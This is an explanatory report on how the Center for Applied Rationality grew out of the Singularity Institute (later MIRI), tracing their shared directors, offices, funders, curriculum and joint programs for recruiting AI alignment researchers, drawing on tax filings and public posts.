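# The Center for Applied Rationality and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: How the Two Organizations Are Tied

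## How CFAR grew out of the Singularity Institute

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are nonprofits based in Berkeley, California. CFAR runs residential workshops, usually a few days long, that teach techniques for reasoning and making decisions. MIRI studies the danger that AI smarter than humans could pose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded MIRI in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, and it was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. CFAR began as a project of the institute and became a separate organization in 2012, though the two continued to share an office and donors.

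Yudkowsky also wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on clear thinking, and the web forum LessWrong grew up around them. Anna Salamon had worked at the institute since 2008 and led the effort that became CFAR. Julia Galef taught at the early workshops and, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, was CFAR's president until 2016. Luke Muehlhauser came to the institute as an intern in April 2011 and was its executive director during the separation. In *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, the mathematician Andrew Critch says he founded CFAR with Salamon, Galef and Michael Smith. He does not list Yudkowsky, although in early 2012 the institute described Yudkowsky and Salamon as the project's leaders.

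CFAR has described its purpose differently over time. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013 gives the mission as reviewing the psychology literature, building tools for clear thinking from it, and teaching them to people who "show promise in using said tools to philanthropic ends". That statement does not mention AI. A more recent version, in Charity Navigator's *Center for Applied Rationality*, includes searching for ways to align machine intelligence, that is, to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It is therefore unclear how far CFAR ever stood apart from the institute's cause, and the papers from its founding are the earliest evidence.

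### Why an AI-risk group taught reasoning

The institute's central worry was an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that had become better than people at designing AI could improve themselves and quickly far surpass human intelligence. Its research aimed at "Friendly AI", meaning AI with stable and beneficial goals. The institute had two reasons for also teaching everyday reasoning, though such lessons seem like a detour from that research.

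The first was that people reasoned badly about the subject. Jennifer Kahn's 2016 profile of CFAR in The New York Times, quoted in Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, describes Yudkowsky finding over the years that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome this problem. A reply to *The Singularity Wars*, a LessWrong post from early 2013, gave much the same account. It said the institute's writing about technology had not attracted enough people who could think sensibly about the future, so Yudkowsky set out to build a community devoted to good thinking before the institute started pushing on AI again. The post's author, having stumbled on the institute's website in 2005, had doubted that this roundabout route was necessary, but conceded in the discussion that the rationality work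 did "a much better job of bringing in good people".

The second reason was money and recruits. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) calls the rationality community "a critical source of funding and talent". LessWrong had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month by then, and the institute aimed to cultivate the site and the wider community "as a resource for Singularity Institute". It also wanted more critical thinkers in the world at large, for recruiting, carrying out projects and fundraising.

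These two reasons fit together well only if people who learn to think more clearly also tend to adopt the institute's view of AI. The institute's staff evidently believed this, but someone who doubted it could see the program as a recruiting funnel.

### The camps of 2011

The teaching began before CFAR existed. In April 2011 Salamon announced a week-long camp in Berkeley, from May 28 to June 4, called *Mini camp on rationality awesomeness and existential risk*. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.) Salamon, Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani were the instructors. The institute paid for tuition, meals and a bed in a shared room. According to the announcement, it needed "more rational, effective people" to reduce existential risk by doing the research, paying for it, or using their influence well. One donor to the institute asked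 in the comments how graduates would reduce the risk, and whether the staff had a long-term plan or were "just trying some things out".

The minicamp was partly improvised. The institute had rented a site for a longer program, the Rationality Boot Camp, and the rental came with a free week at the start. Staff used that week for the minicamp because readers had complained that the boot camp's ten weeks were too long for them. Within days of the announcement, 112 people applied for just over 20 places. *The first four days* (2011), a post dated Sunday, June 12, on a blog that participant John Faben started about the boot camp, places the boot camp's first sessions on the preceding Wednesday, four days after the minicamp ended.

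Minicamp participants filled in an anonymous exit survey, and Salamon published the results the next spring in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012). On a scale from zero to ten, the median answer was 10 for whether they were glad they had come and 7.5 for whether their lives would go significantly differently as a result. People at the end of an intense week with new friends are poor judges of its lasting effect, so these answers are weak evidence that the training worked. They are better evidence of demand, and together with the applications they gave the institute reason to think that rationality training could support an organization of its own.

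### The plan to hand over the teaching

Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, signed the August 2011 plan. One of the opportunities it lists is to "spin off rationality training to another organization" so that the institute could focus on Friendly AI research. The matching goal was to encourage a new organization to begin the kind of teaching the institute had done at the two camps.

The institute's three strategies in the plan were to solve research problems, to gather people and resources, and to improve how the organization itself worked. The plan lists the new organization under the third, next to publishing tax forms and securing lines of credit, and lists the cultivation of LessWrong and of critical thinking under the second. So the institute meant to stop running classes but keep its interest in the people who took them. Under the same plan, Yudkowsky would finish a set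 of books on rationality and then return to Friendly AI.

According to Rice and Naik, the legal entity that became CFAR was incorporated as the Feynman Foundation, with articles dated July 18, 2011, during the boot camp and a few weeks before the plan came out. Siviq's *Center for Applied Rationality*, a page of data from CFAR's first tax return, lists the officers for 2012 as William Ryan, Michael Keenan and Divia Melwani, all unpaid and listed at zero hours a week. None of them is among the four people usually credited as founders. Melwani's name links the foundation to the minicamp, which suggests that people around the camps had begun the paperwork before the institute announced the goal. They may instead have set up the foundation for some other purpose and let the project use it later.

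### Building CFAR inside the institute

The institute's monthly reports cover the project through 2012. MIRI's website now shows many of these posts with the new name substituted for the old, so a February 2012 report appears to come from the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", a name the institute did not yet use. Scattered uses of "SI" reveal the substitution.

According to MIRI's *Progress Report, February 2012* (2012), Salamon and Yudkowsky "continued to lead the development" of an organization temporarily named Rationality Group. The institute would launch it soon, in line with the strategic plan, and could then concentrate on AI risk. The team was writing lessons, testing them weekly on small groups, and revising them. One finished lesson covered the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of sticking with something because of what one has already spent on it. The group was also hiring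 curriculum developers and taking advice on fundraising.

At the end of March Salamon announced three more minicamps, for May, June and July, to be taught by Yudkowsky, Salamon, Galef, Critch, Muehlhauser and Smith. The title no longer included the words "existential risk". In 2011 the exercises were for applying rationality to "your life, your goals, and existential risk reduction", and in 2012 the last item became "the making of a better world". Participants could talk to people from the Singularity Institute about philanthropy, "entirely optionally". They now had to pay $650 for three days or $1,500 for eight.

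The institute still rented the houses and retreat centers for the camps, and some readers noticed. One, who liked the camps and expected to apply, urged the organizers to publish a cost breakdown to show that "whatever this is, it's not an SIAI fundraiser" (SIAI was another abbreviation for the institute). A team member replied with figures for lodging and pay and concluded that it was definitely not a fundraiser. That seems right, since about five people worked full time for more than a month before each camp, most of them for $3,000 a month, and Salamon wrote that the fees did not cover enough to sustain the camps in the long run. The institute hoped to gain people from the camps rather than money.

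The final name appeared in MIRI's *Progress Report, April 2012* (2012), which the institute published on May 8. The same report shows that the two purposes still overlapped closely. Several staff were preparing SPARC, a rationality camp for high school students with exceptional mathematical ability. They described it as related to the spin-off and as "a major step forward" in finding young mathematicians who might be useful in the institute's research. The strategic plan had proposed a similar summer program, also in the hope of finding future researchers, if fundraising grew by $500,000.

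### When CFAR became a charity

The sources disagree by almost a year on when CFAR gained tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charities. Rice and Naik date the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) approval to July 26, 2011, when the organization was still the Feynman Foundation. But the institute's July 2012 newsletter (MIRI, 2012) describes CFAR as "recently granted 501c3 status", and Muehlhauser also called the approval recent that month.

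Muehlhauser was almost certainly right. A nonprofit-lookup page based on IRS data, *Center for Applied Rationality*, dates the ruling to June 2012. The earlier date is probably the effective date of the exemption, which IRS approval letters give separately from the date of the letter. When the IRS (2010) approved the Litquake Foundation, for example, it dated the letter June 15, 2010, but made the exemption effective from September 30, 2009. Rice and Naik also say that the articles of incorporation were approved on July 26, 2011, which would be a likely effective date for the exemption. A ruling in June 2012 would have gone to the Feynman Foundation, because the corporation didn't change its name to Center for Applied Rationality until July 10, 2012.

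This also explains why CFAR's documents give different founding years. Its 2013 tax return gives 2011, when the corporation was formed, and its *Official Records* page gives 2012, when the organization people know as CFAR took shape.

### Muehlhauser's review and the separation

In mid-July 2012, Muehlhauser publicly reported on the institute's progress toward each goal in its strategic plan. He judged the launch of CFAR to be perhaps the most impressive thing the institute had done all year, because dozens of smaller pieces had to work together. It was also the main reason the institute was somewhat behind where he had hoped it would be. The staff had put a great deal of effort into CFAR, and it had turned out better at launch than he expected.

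Financial concerns added to the pressure. One donor had not paid a $46,000 pledge, and supporters were anxious for the institute to move from building a movement to doing research. Muehlhauser wanted the same change and considered the spin-off a substantial part of narrowing the institute's work to research. Yet the review also counted CFAR's early activities as progress toward two of the institute's goals, cultivating the rationality community and building ties with humanists and critical thinkers, which suggests that Muehlhauser, as executive director, still saw CFAR's work as connected to the institute's.

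The July newsletter shows most clearly what CFAR stood to gain from being a separate organization. CFAR could address anyone who wanted to make better decisions, and it hoped for a community of tens of thousands, including entrepreneurs, programmers, students and philanthropists. Few of them would have sought out an institute devoted to superhuman AI. CFAR would also run randomized controlled trials of its teaching. Yudkowsky's readers were part of its audience from the start. *Center for Applied Rationality*, a page on the website of his Harry Potter fan fiction, HPMOR, introduced CFAR as a new nonprofit teaching "science-based rationality skills".

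By the end of the year, CFAR had separated from the Singularity Institute. In the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser announced the biggest change in its operations since 2006. Singularity University, a separate organization that taught and promoted new technology, had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute would change its name to avoid confusion. After 12 years spent largely on building a movement, it would put a much larger share of its funds into research. Muehlhauser wrote that the "now-separate" CFAR was developing the institute's "interests in rationality training", so he still described CFAR's work as pursuing the institute's interests. Their fundraising was more clearly separate. During the summer, donors had been able to earmark gifts for CFAR within the institute's own matching drive, but now CFAR was about to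 run its own fundraiser.

The accounts suggest that the institute paid most of the cost of the launch. CFAR reported total spending of $3,219 for 2012, according to Siviq, but by Salamon's figures, staff time alone for the three minicamps would have cost roughly $45,000. CFAR also recorded only $20,000 in program revenue, although two dozen people at each camp would have paid about $67,000 at full price. Scholarships could explain some of the gap in revenue but hardly the low spending. Most likely, the bulk of the camps' income and spending went through the institute's accounts, though the returns do not prove it. In 2013, its first full year as a separate organization, CFAR reported nine employees and spending of $644,478, with Salamon as its principal officer.

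## What public records show about boards, staff, offices and money

US charities above a modest size file a yearly tax return, Form 990, that anyone can read. It lists a charity's address, its directors and officers, its best-paid employees, and its total income and spending, but the public version leaves out donors' names. Readers can use these returns, along with grant announcements and the two organizations' websites, to check how separate CFAR and MIRI became after 2012.

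### Offices

At first the two organizations shared offices. In July 2013 MIRI announced that it and "its child organization CFAR" had worked for several months in an office on the outskirts of Berkeley that was much too small. At the end of June they had taken over the third floor of 2030 Addison Street, two blocks from the university campus. MIRI gave three reasons for sharing. Each organization could use the other's space for short periods, such as when MIRI held a week-long research workshop. They could share printers and other equipment. And both could benefit from contact between their two communities. The third reason is more specific to these two organizations, because MIRI had long hoped to find researchers and donors among people interested in rationality.

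CFAR seems to have paid little for the space. In its 2013 return, it reported $11,136 in occupancy costs, less than 2 percent of its spending. MIRI may have paid most of the rent, which would have subsidized CFAR, but the return does not include the terms of the arrangement.

The arrangement probably lasted more than six years. Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists the seventh floor of the same building as MIRI's address on the returns filed in October 2015 and November 2016. By the autumn of 2019 both organizations were at 2036 Bancroft Way. That address is on CFAR's *Form 990* (2019), signed on October 30, and, according to Civic Intelligence, on the return MIRI filed two weeks later. CFAR (2021) was still using it in November 2021. A tax form's address shows where an organization received its mail but can't establish how much the two staffs worked together.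 Still, the shared floor in 2013 and the matching addresses in 2019 make continuous sharing likely. It ended sometime between November 2019 and March 2024, when CFAR signed a return with a new address.

### Legal control

MIRI's phrase "child organization" most likely described where CFAR had come from, since CFAR's 2013 return suggests that MIRI didn't control it. CFAR answered "No" to the question of whether it was related to any other organization. On this form, two nonprofits are related mainly when one controls the other or the same people control both, usually through a majority of the board. CFAR also reported that no outsider had the power to elect its directors or approve their decisions. Still, MIRI used the phrase seven months after calling CFAR "now-separate".

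The form defines control narrowly, so two charities could share a floor, a director and several programs and still truthfully answer "No". CFAR's answer is good evidence that it was not a subsidiary, but it reveals little about how closely the two organizations worked together.

### Directors and staff

The clearest formal tie between the two organizations is Anna Salamon. ProPublica's *Center for Applied Rationality*, which collects CFAR's filings, lists her as president or executive director in every year from 2013 to 2023, with pay that peaked at $57,000. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects MIRI's filings, lists her as an unpaid director in every year from 2015 to 2024 but not in 2014, so the overlap either began or resumed in 2015. By this measure, the two organizations were more closely tied a few years after their separation than in 2014.

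Salamon's single vote on each board was not enough to control either one. CFAR had three voting directors in 2013 and again in 2022, and MIRI's 2022 return lists five. But Salamon also ran CFAR for much of the period, and a director of both organizations would know the plans and budgets of both. The two organizations' interests could conflict, for example over whether CFAR should steer its students toward work on AI. CFAR reported in 2013 that it had a written conflict-of-interest policy and required yearly disclosures.

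Salamon described the double role in 2019. Salamon had worked with CFAR for between about 25 and 60 hours a week since its founding, was heavily involved in its strategy, and expected to remain so for at least a year. Salamon spent most other working hours on MIRI, though not as an employee. That work included helping with MIRI's hiring and running AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of short workshops that both organizations staffed. Some of it also counted as work for CFAR. Over the years, Salamon had shifted attention between the two organizations, partly according to what each needed.

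This account shows that MIRI was getting a substantial amount of unpaid work from a leader of CFAR. MIRI's tax returns list Salamon's pay as zero, which a reader could take to mean that Salamon was an outside director who came to a few meetings a year. The account is Salamon's own, but it was a public answer to questions about who was running CFAR, and colleagues at both organizations could have corrected it.

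The boards also drew on the same group of donors. The Singularity Institute named eight people who put up $115,000 in matching funds for its winter fundraiser in 2012. One of them, Michael Blume, was an unpaid officer or board member of CFAR from 2013 to 2021. Two others, Edwin Evans and Kevin Fischer, appear as MIRI directors in 2014, the earliest year for which ProPublica gives names. Blume's link to both organizations is unsurprising for a spin-off and doesn't show that he acted for MIRI on CFAR's board.

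Moves between the two staffs are harder to trace. The returns name officers and only the better-paid employees, and CFAR paid its leaders just $42,000 a year from 2013 to 2015, so most of its staff would not have appeared. One clear case is Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from October 2015 to October 2018. MIRI's returns list Sabien as an employee in 2022, with pay of $158,459, and again in 2024. At least on these records, Sabien joined MIRI years after leaving CFAR, which is better evidence that the two organizations hired from the same pool of people than that one lent staff to the other.

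### Payments between the two

CFAR's website records at least one direct payment from MIRI. The first entry under recent grants is from MIRI, "for programs targeting AI Safety researchers", with no amount or date. The money presumably went toward AIRCS or a similar program. Even without a figure, the grant is strong evidence of a tie, because MIRI's managers must have decided that CFAR's work was worth paying for from MIRI's own budget.

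Tax returns don't reliably show whether MIRI paid CFAR for workshops. A charity has to name any US organization to which it grants more than $5,000, but it usually has to name a seller of services only if the bill is over $100,000 and among its five largest. MIRI could have paid for workshops with a grant or as a customer. CFAR's return gives only its total income from programs, which rose from $162,738 in 2019 to $483,937 in 2020, although the pandemic stopped most in-person teaching that year. Fees from another organization could explain the increase, but so could late payments for earlier workshops.

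The form has also become less useful for this purpose. On the 2013 version, CFAR answered "No" to whether it had done business with any organization that one of its directors or officers also helped to run. The 2022 version covers only entities that directors or officers control by more than 35 percent, and one shared director would not put MIRI in that category. CFAR made no grants in 2013, its first full year, so it was not passing donations back to MIRI that year.

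### Shared funders

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded both organizations but had doubts about both. In 2016 it recommended $1,035,000 over two years for CFAR, including $120,000 for a European version of SPARC, the camp for mathematically gifted students. It did so although it considered CFAR's management and operations below its usual standard. The same year it gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, dates the MIRI grant to August on its page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

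The two organizations' funding then diverged. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an outside expert's very positive review of one piece of MIRI's mathematical research was a main reason for a much larger grant in 2017, when the funder aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists a $1,000,000 grant to CFAR in 2018. In February 2020, CFAR received what Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* called an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of operations.

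| Year | To CFAR | To MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,035,000 over two years | $500,000 |
| 2017 | – | $3,750,000 over three years |
| 2018 | $1,000,000 | – |
| 2019 | – | $2,652,500 over two years |
| 2020 | $375,000 | $6,243,750 or $7,703,750 |

The table omits grants for narrower purposes, such as $150,000 for a MIRI project to retrain people for AI safety work. The lower figure for MIRI in 2020 comes from Good Ventures and the higher one from Open Philanthropy. The $1.46 million difference may have come from another donor whom Open Philanthropy advised. With either figure, MIRI received more than five times as much as CFAR over the five years. Open Philanthropy gave CFAR another $700,000 for SPARC in 2022, so its exit was not complete.

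A common funder is weaker evidence of a tie than a common director or a direct payment. Open Philanthropy cared about AI risk for its own reasons and could have funded both organizations even if they had no contact with each other. Most groups in a field this small share donors. A common director takes part in the decisions of both organizations, and a direct payment requires one organization to decide to fund the other. Open Philanthropy also seems to have judged the two separately in 2020, since it was winding down its general support for CFAR in the same month it made its largest grant to MIRI.

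The 2016 grant to CFAR offers better evidence of a tie than the shared money does. Part of Open Philanthropy's case for the grant was that a CFAR program had helped MIRI recruit researchers. CFAR's proposal, *Metrics and Milestones*, set targets such as prompt financial reports, a cleaned-up donor database and clear job descriptions. CFAR consulted MIRI's staff in choosing these targets and planned to draw on their expertise, because MIRI had already been through the process of "shoring up their nonprofit fundamentals". Such help is ordinary between friendly organizations, but it suggests that in 2016 MIRI had more experience running a nonprofit than CFAR did, and that CFAR was comfortable telling a funder so.

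Other donors gave to both. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists contributors of at least $500,000, including Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports work on existential risk. CFAR lists Tallinn too. BERI provided half of CFAR's roughly $2.2 million in revenue for 2018, according to a December 2019 financial overview excerpted in CFAR's *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity’s future*. CFAR's tax return shows $3.9 million in revenue for that year, so the two documents must count income differently. BERI's share of the larger total would be closer to 30 percent.

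The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, had given CFAR more than $1.6 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. The fund isn't on MIRI's list of largest contributors, although smaller gifts would not appear there.

MIRI also had large donors of its own, including several anonymous investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021, while CFAR received $4.4 million. In 2013 MIRI spent only about 9 percent more than CFAR, but by 2019 it was spending nearly three times as much.

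### The most recent filings

CFAR and MIRI no longer share an official address. In its return for 2022, CFAR gave 2740 Telegraph Avenue in Berkeley and reported buying the Rose Garden Inn that year to expand its research center. Civic Intelligence's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists the same street address. MIRI's return for 2024, signed in November 2025, gives a private mailbox on Market Street in San Francisco. MIRI's staff may still work near Berkeley, since a mailbox is weak evidence of where people work and the phone number still has the area code for Berkeley and Oakland.

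Salamon is still the only person on both boards in the latest filings on ProPublica. CFAR's 2023 return lists Salamon as president, and Divia Caroline Eden and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz as board members. Eden is very likely the Divia Melwani who taught at the 2011 minicamp and was an officer of CFAR in 2012. MIRI's 2024 return lists Yudkowsky as chair, Blake Borgeson as secretary, and Salamon and Evans as board members. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was also a director in 2022 and probably still is.

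CFAR's returns now mostly cover work other than its workshops. In 2022, about $9 million of its $9.9 million in program spending appears to have gone to Lightcone, a project within CFAR that runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. Workshop fees that year came to only $27,480. Sometime between its 2018 and 2022 returns, CFAR also adopted its newer mission statement, which includes aligning machine intelligence. That wording brings CFAR closer to MIRI's cause, but Lightcone's growth explains the change better than any new formal tie to MIRI. The number of directors known to serve on both boards had not risen, and the shared office was ending or had already ended.

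## The curriculum and the joint recruitment programs

CFAR and MIRI shared a director and an office, which gave them many chances to influence each other. This influence is clearest in CFAR's classes, which drew on Yudkowsky's essays, and in the retreats and workshops the two organizations ran together from 2015 to early 2020, partly to find researchers for MIRI.

### Yudkowsky's influence on the classes

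Yudkowsky influenced the classes mainly through his writing. In a fundraising post from December 2025, CFAR still described its older material as "descended from Eliezer's Sequences", a set of his essays. In CFAR's *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a public question-and-answer session on LessWrong, Salamon recalled that the initial workshops had worked only for people who had already read the Sequences. By the end of 2013, the staff believed that the workshops also suited analytical newcomers, such as a police officer and a Spanish teacher.

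Yudkowsky also contributed directly to the early lessons. He was announced as a teacher for the 2012 minicamps, and on March 29, 2012, he posted "Check Consequentialism" on LessWrong. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* connects the post with a contest for exercises to teach particular mental skills. The staff awarded several prizes. The contest suggests that they knew which skills they wanted to teach but had trouble finding ways to practice them.

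In 2019, CFAR instructor Adam Scholl described an exercise based on *A Human's Guide to Words*, a group of essays in the Sequences about the confusion that arises when people lose track of what a word refers to. At AIRCS workshops, Scholl often met participants who doubted whether a claim such as "x is good" meant anything. Scholl would point to a nearby tree and describe it as a member of a family of organisms, as the kind of thing people call a "tree", and as an arrangement of particles. Whether the tree is "strong" depends on whether the speaker means its chance of falling over or its molecular bonds. Similarly, whether a goal is "good" depends on whether the speaker is judging it by society's consensus, their own current preferences, or the preferences they might have after more thought. Scholl said these conversations often cleared up the confusion. The exercise was still done one-on-one,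 but Scholl was thinking of making it into a class.

CFAR took many of its best-known techniques from elsewhere. When it announced a series of workshops in 2022, CFAR said it had taken trigger-action plans straight from academic literature. In these plans, a person decides in advance to do a specific thing whenever a specific cue occurs. CFAR adapted Focusing, an introspection technique, from the psychologist Eugene Gendlin. CFAR itself developed double crux and goal factoring. In double crux, two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. In goal factoring, a person lists what they want from an activity and looks for better ways to get each thing.

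MIRI's researchers contributed ideas too. A few of them spent several days with CFAR's staff in November 2017. Duncan Sabien, then CFAR's curriculum director, noticed that several CFAR techniques dealt with a problem much like one in MIRI's research. MIRI was asking how much to let a superintelligent AI do when it disagrees with its creators, and CFAR's students face a similar question when they consider breaking a commitment to themselves. CFAR (2017) reported that such ideas went into an advanced workshop that December.

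By 2019 Ben Pace, who had attended CFAR events, worried that the Sequences had too little influence on them. He guessed that at least a quarter of recent attendees had not read the essays, and he was not sure that all the staff had. Salamon replied that many participants since 2013 had not read them, and that a four-day workshop was too short to teach most of the skills in the Sequences. Instead, CFAR gave participants a printed volume of the essays and a copy of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. So Yudkowsky seems to have shaped CFAR's general approach and reading list more than the techniques people practiced.

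### The summer programs

In April 2015 Salamon announced that CFAR would run the three-week MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) for MIRI that July. CFAR looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites. Applicants signed up for an interview, and the program was free for those CFAR invited. The program would go ahead only if CFAR found at least 14 good participants.

Salamon admitted the program was a last-minute idea but said it could not have been planned a year earlier. AI risk had since become more respectable, so more mathematicians were interested. Running a program for MIRI also fit better with CFAR's branding and its ability to appeal to a wide audience. Evidently CFAR's leaders had worried that working openly for MIRI would put people off.

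CFAR ran the program from July 7 to 26 with MIRI's money, and ran another at MIRI's request in 2016. In 2017 MIRI did not need CFAR to run one. CFAR, which had made AI safety its focus in late 2016, held one anyway in September, as the AI Summer Fellows Program (AISFP), because it wanted to get better at helping people tackle AI risk. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) lists running the program with CFAR among MIRI's steps toward growth, so MIRI still took part.

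CFAR and MIRI's *AI Summer Fellows Program* announces a program from June 27 to July 14, with 20 to 24 participants. The announcement gives no year, but it must be 2018, because the 2017 program took place in September and those of 2015, 2016 and 2019 had the MSFP name. The program had four parts:

- CFAR's techniques, including advanced ones from its workshops for alumni.
- The style of reasoning in the Sequences, which participants would apply to AI and to philosophical puzzles.
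- Forecasting how AI might develop, along the lines of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
- Alignment research, with crash courses in reflection, decision theory and logical uncertainty (how to judge the likelihood of mathematical claims that no one has yet proved or disproved).

A MIRI staff member would interview the finalists. MIRI therefore had a say in who came, and could then watch the participants try the kind of research it did.

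The fifth program ran from August 9 to 24, 2019, at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. CFAR and MIRI wanted mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers with a serious interest in technical work on alignment. Applications closed on March 31, and the organizers interviewed finalists and made their decisions in April. Staff from both organizations ran the retreat and taught CFAR's techniques and MIRI's view of AI safety. Participants then spent several days working with MIRI's staff on open research questions.

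According to CFAR's *May Newsletter*, MIRI considered the 2018 program very successful because participants had written up interesting ideas. MIRI apparently judged the programs by the research they produced as well as by the number of people it could hire.

### How people moved to MIRI

In January 2017, CFAR published case studies of its alumni, including five MIRI researchers, and asked what might have happened if these people had never come to its programs (CFAR, 2017).

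| Researcher | CFAR program | Work at MIRI | Likely path without CFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick LaVictoire | Workshop, 2012 | Joined in 2015 | About a 30% chance of working at MIRI, instead of 60% |
| Benya Fallenstein | Workshop, July 2013 | First major research hire after MIRI's turn to technical research | No estimate, but had been very hesitant to take the job |
| Jessica Taylor | Workshop, January 2015 | Joined in August 2015 | A delay, and a 10–50% chance of never joining |
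| Scott Garrabrant | MSFP, 2015 | Joined in December 2015 | Probably joining six months later, possibly taking an academic post |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | MSFP, 2015 | Research associate | Had expected to wait several years before contributing |

Three of the five came through ordinary workshops, so MIRI gained researchers from CFAR even when recruiting was not the stated purpose. Fallenstein's case may have mattered most. After the 2013 workshop, a CFAR staff member helped Fallenstein work out why leaving a PhD program felt so bad, and the two found the problems were fixable. Fallenstein then joined MIRI and asked about Nate Soares, who became a researcher there in 2014 and executive director in 2015. Soares expected that getting involved would otherwise have taken at least a couple of years longer.

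The summer program helped recruit Garrabrant, who had already made progress on MIRI's problems as a graduate student and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoctoral position. After the program, Garrabrant finished a PhD in five months to start at MIRI sooner.

Not all of the gains lasted. MIRI (2017) announced in July that Benson-Tilsen had become a full-time researcher but that Taylor and LaVictoire had left. Soares also estimated that 5 to 10 percent of MIRI's research output came from personal effectiveness that staff had gained through CFAR. His estimate is an informed impression, as he had no way to measure the effect.

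In its December 2017 impact report, CFAR counted 159 alumni, out of 894, whose expected good effect on the world had clearly grown with CFAR's help (CFAR, 2017). Fifteen of these had worked at MIRI or collaborated with it, less than 2 percent of all alumni. Another 28 had taken concrete steps toward a career in technical AI safety but did not yet have a job or track record in the field. CFAR's staff also rated the size of each person's gain, and by these ratings the AI-focused programs did about 3.3 times as much good per participant as ordinary workshops.

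That comparison can't separate the effect of the programs from the selection of participants. People who apply to a retreat on alignment research are more likely to take jobs in alignment whether or not they attend. CFAR had no comparison group, such as applicants who had narrowly missed a place. It interviewed some of its most successful alumni in depth, and all 12 of those working directly on AI safety had known about the subject before they came. For eight of them it had already been a major focus.

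CFAR's evidence had other weaknesses, most of which it acknowledged. About half the alumni did not answer its survey, and its own staff decided who counted as a success. CFAR also left five people on whom it seemed to have had little effect out of the detailed profiles, so the profiles are better evidence of how CFAR could change a career than of how often it did. The fairest reading is that CFAR sped up or tipped some decisions by people already close to MIRI.

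### What the recruits were worth

Recruiting people for MIRI is valuable only if MIRI puts them to good use. Open Philanthropy considered this when it decided on its 2016 grant to CFAR. It thought the 2015 summer program had succeeded in recruiting researchers for MIRI, and named it as a possible exception to CFAR's limited improvement over the previous two years. When it made the decision, it guessed that these recruits might be quite valuable. After it finished evaluating MIRI, it reported a "substantially lower estimate of the value of this activity", though it remained quite unsure.

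Part of the uncertainty came from MIRI's research, which often fell outside any academic field, so Open Philanthropy knew of relatively few people with the right background to judge it. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more money in 2017, partly because of an outside review, very likely of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Garrabrant was primarily responsible for that work, and Soares considered it MIRI's most important result in five years. If the review was of logical induction, Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate may have been too low for at least one of the recruits.

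Open Philanthropy also wanted more people with experience in AI or machine learning to work on AI risk, and worried that CFAR might mainly attract people without that experience. The next joint program was aimed at computer scientists.

### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

The first AIRCS workshop took place in February 2018, and seven more followed that year. Some CFAR staff started AIRCS as a largely independent project that occasionally used CFAR's logistical support, but it grew into one of CFAR's main activities. MIRI paid the direct expenses and lent researchers to help run the workshops. Participants attended for free, and the organizers covered their travel from anywhere in the world.

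The joint announcement of the 2019 summer program gives the length of an AIRCS workshop as five days, while MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* gives it as four. The two sources probably count the same event differently, since one participant recalled four days and five nights. Estimates of how often the workshops ran range from once every two months to about nine times a year. With roughly 15 participants each, the workshops would have had about 200 to 270 places in total by early 2020. Fewer people than that attended, because some came more than once. Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who worked with MIRI, had been to about eight or ten.

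The staff looked for participants in communities whose way of thinking seemed suited to the problem, such as the functional programming community, which uses a style of programming close to mathematics. This suited MIRI, which was urging software engineers to join research that it kept private by default. Applicants could not read much about that work in advance, so several days with the staff would have helped them decide whether to do it.

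In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur, a computer scientist from France, describes the process as a candidate. He applied to MIRI in 2019 after Yudkowsky shared a call for software engineers. He took an online quiz and had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, the second one technical. MIRI then paid him for a two-day programming task and invited him to a workshop before making its decision. There he took small-group classes that each lasted a little over an hour. Many covered CFAR techniques such as double crux and Focusing, which participants practiced on either an AI problem or a personal one. MIRI turned him down about half a week after the workshop.

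Buck Shlegeris, the recruiter who had handled Arthur's application, thought Arthur had misunderstood some of what the staff said, but confirmed that the workshop had been decisive. Shlegeris had guessed that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI right away, and the workshop showed that this was right.

Arthur found it extremely awkward to talk about his feelings in group exercises while MIRI was considering him for an internship. Shlegeris agreed that combining a workshop with a job interview was awkward and did not know how to do it better. Salamon replied that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program for MIRI and that the staff hoped participants would go into various kinds of AI safety work. Arthur was only one applicant, but his account and the recruiter's confirmation are good evidence that AIRCS served as a late stage of MIRI's hiring for at least some people.

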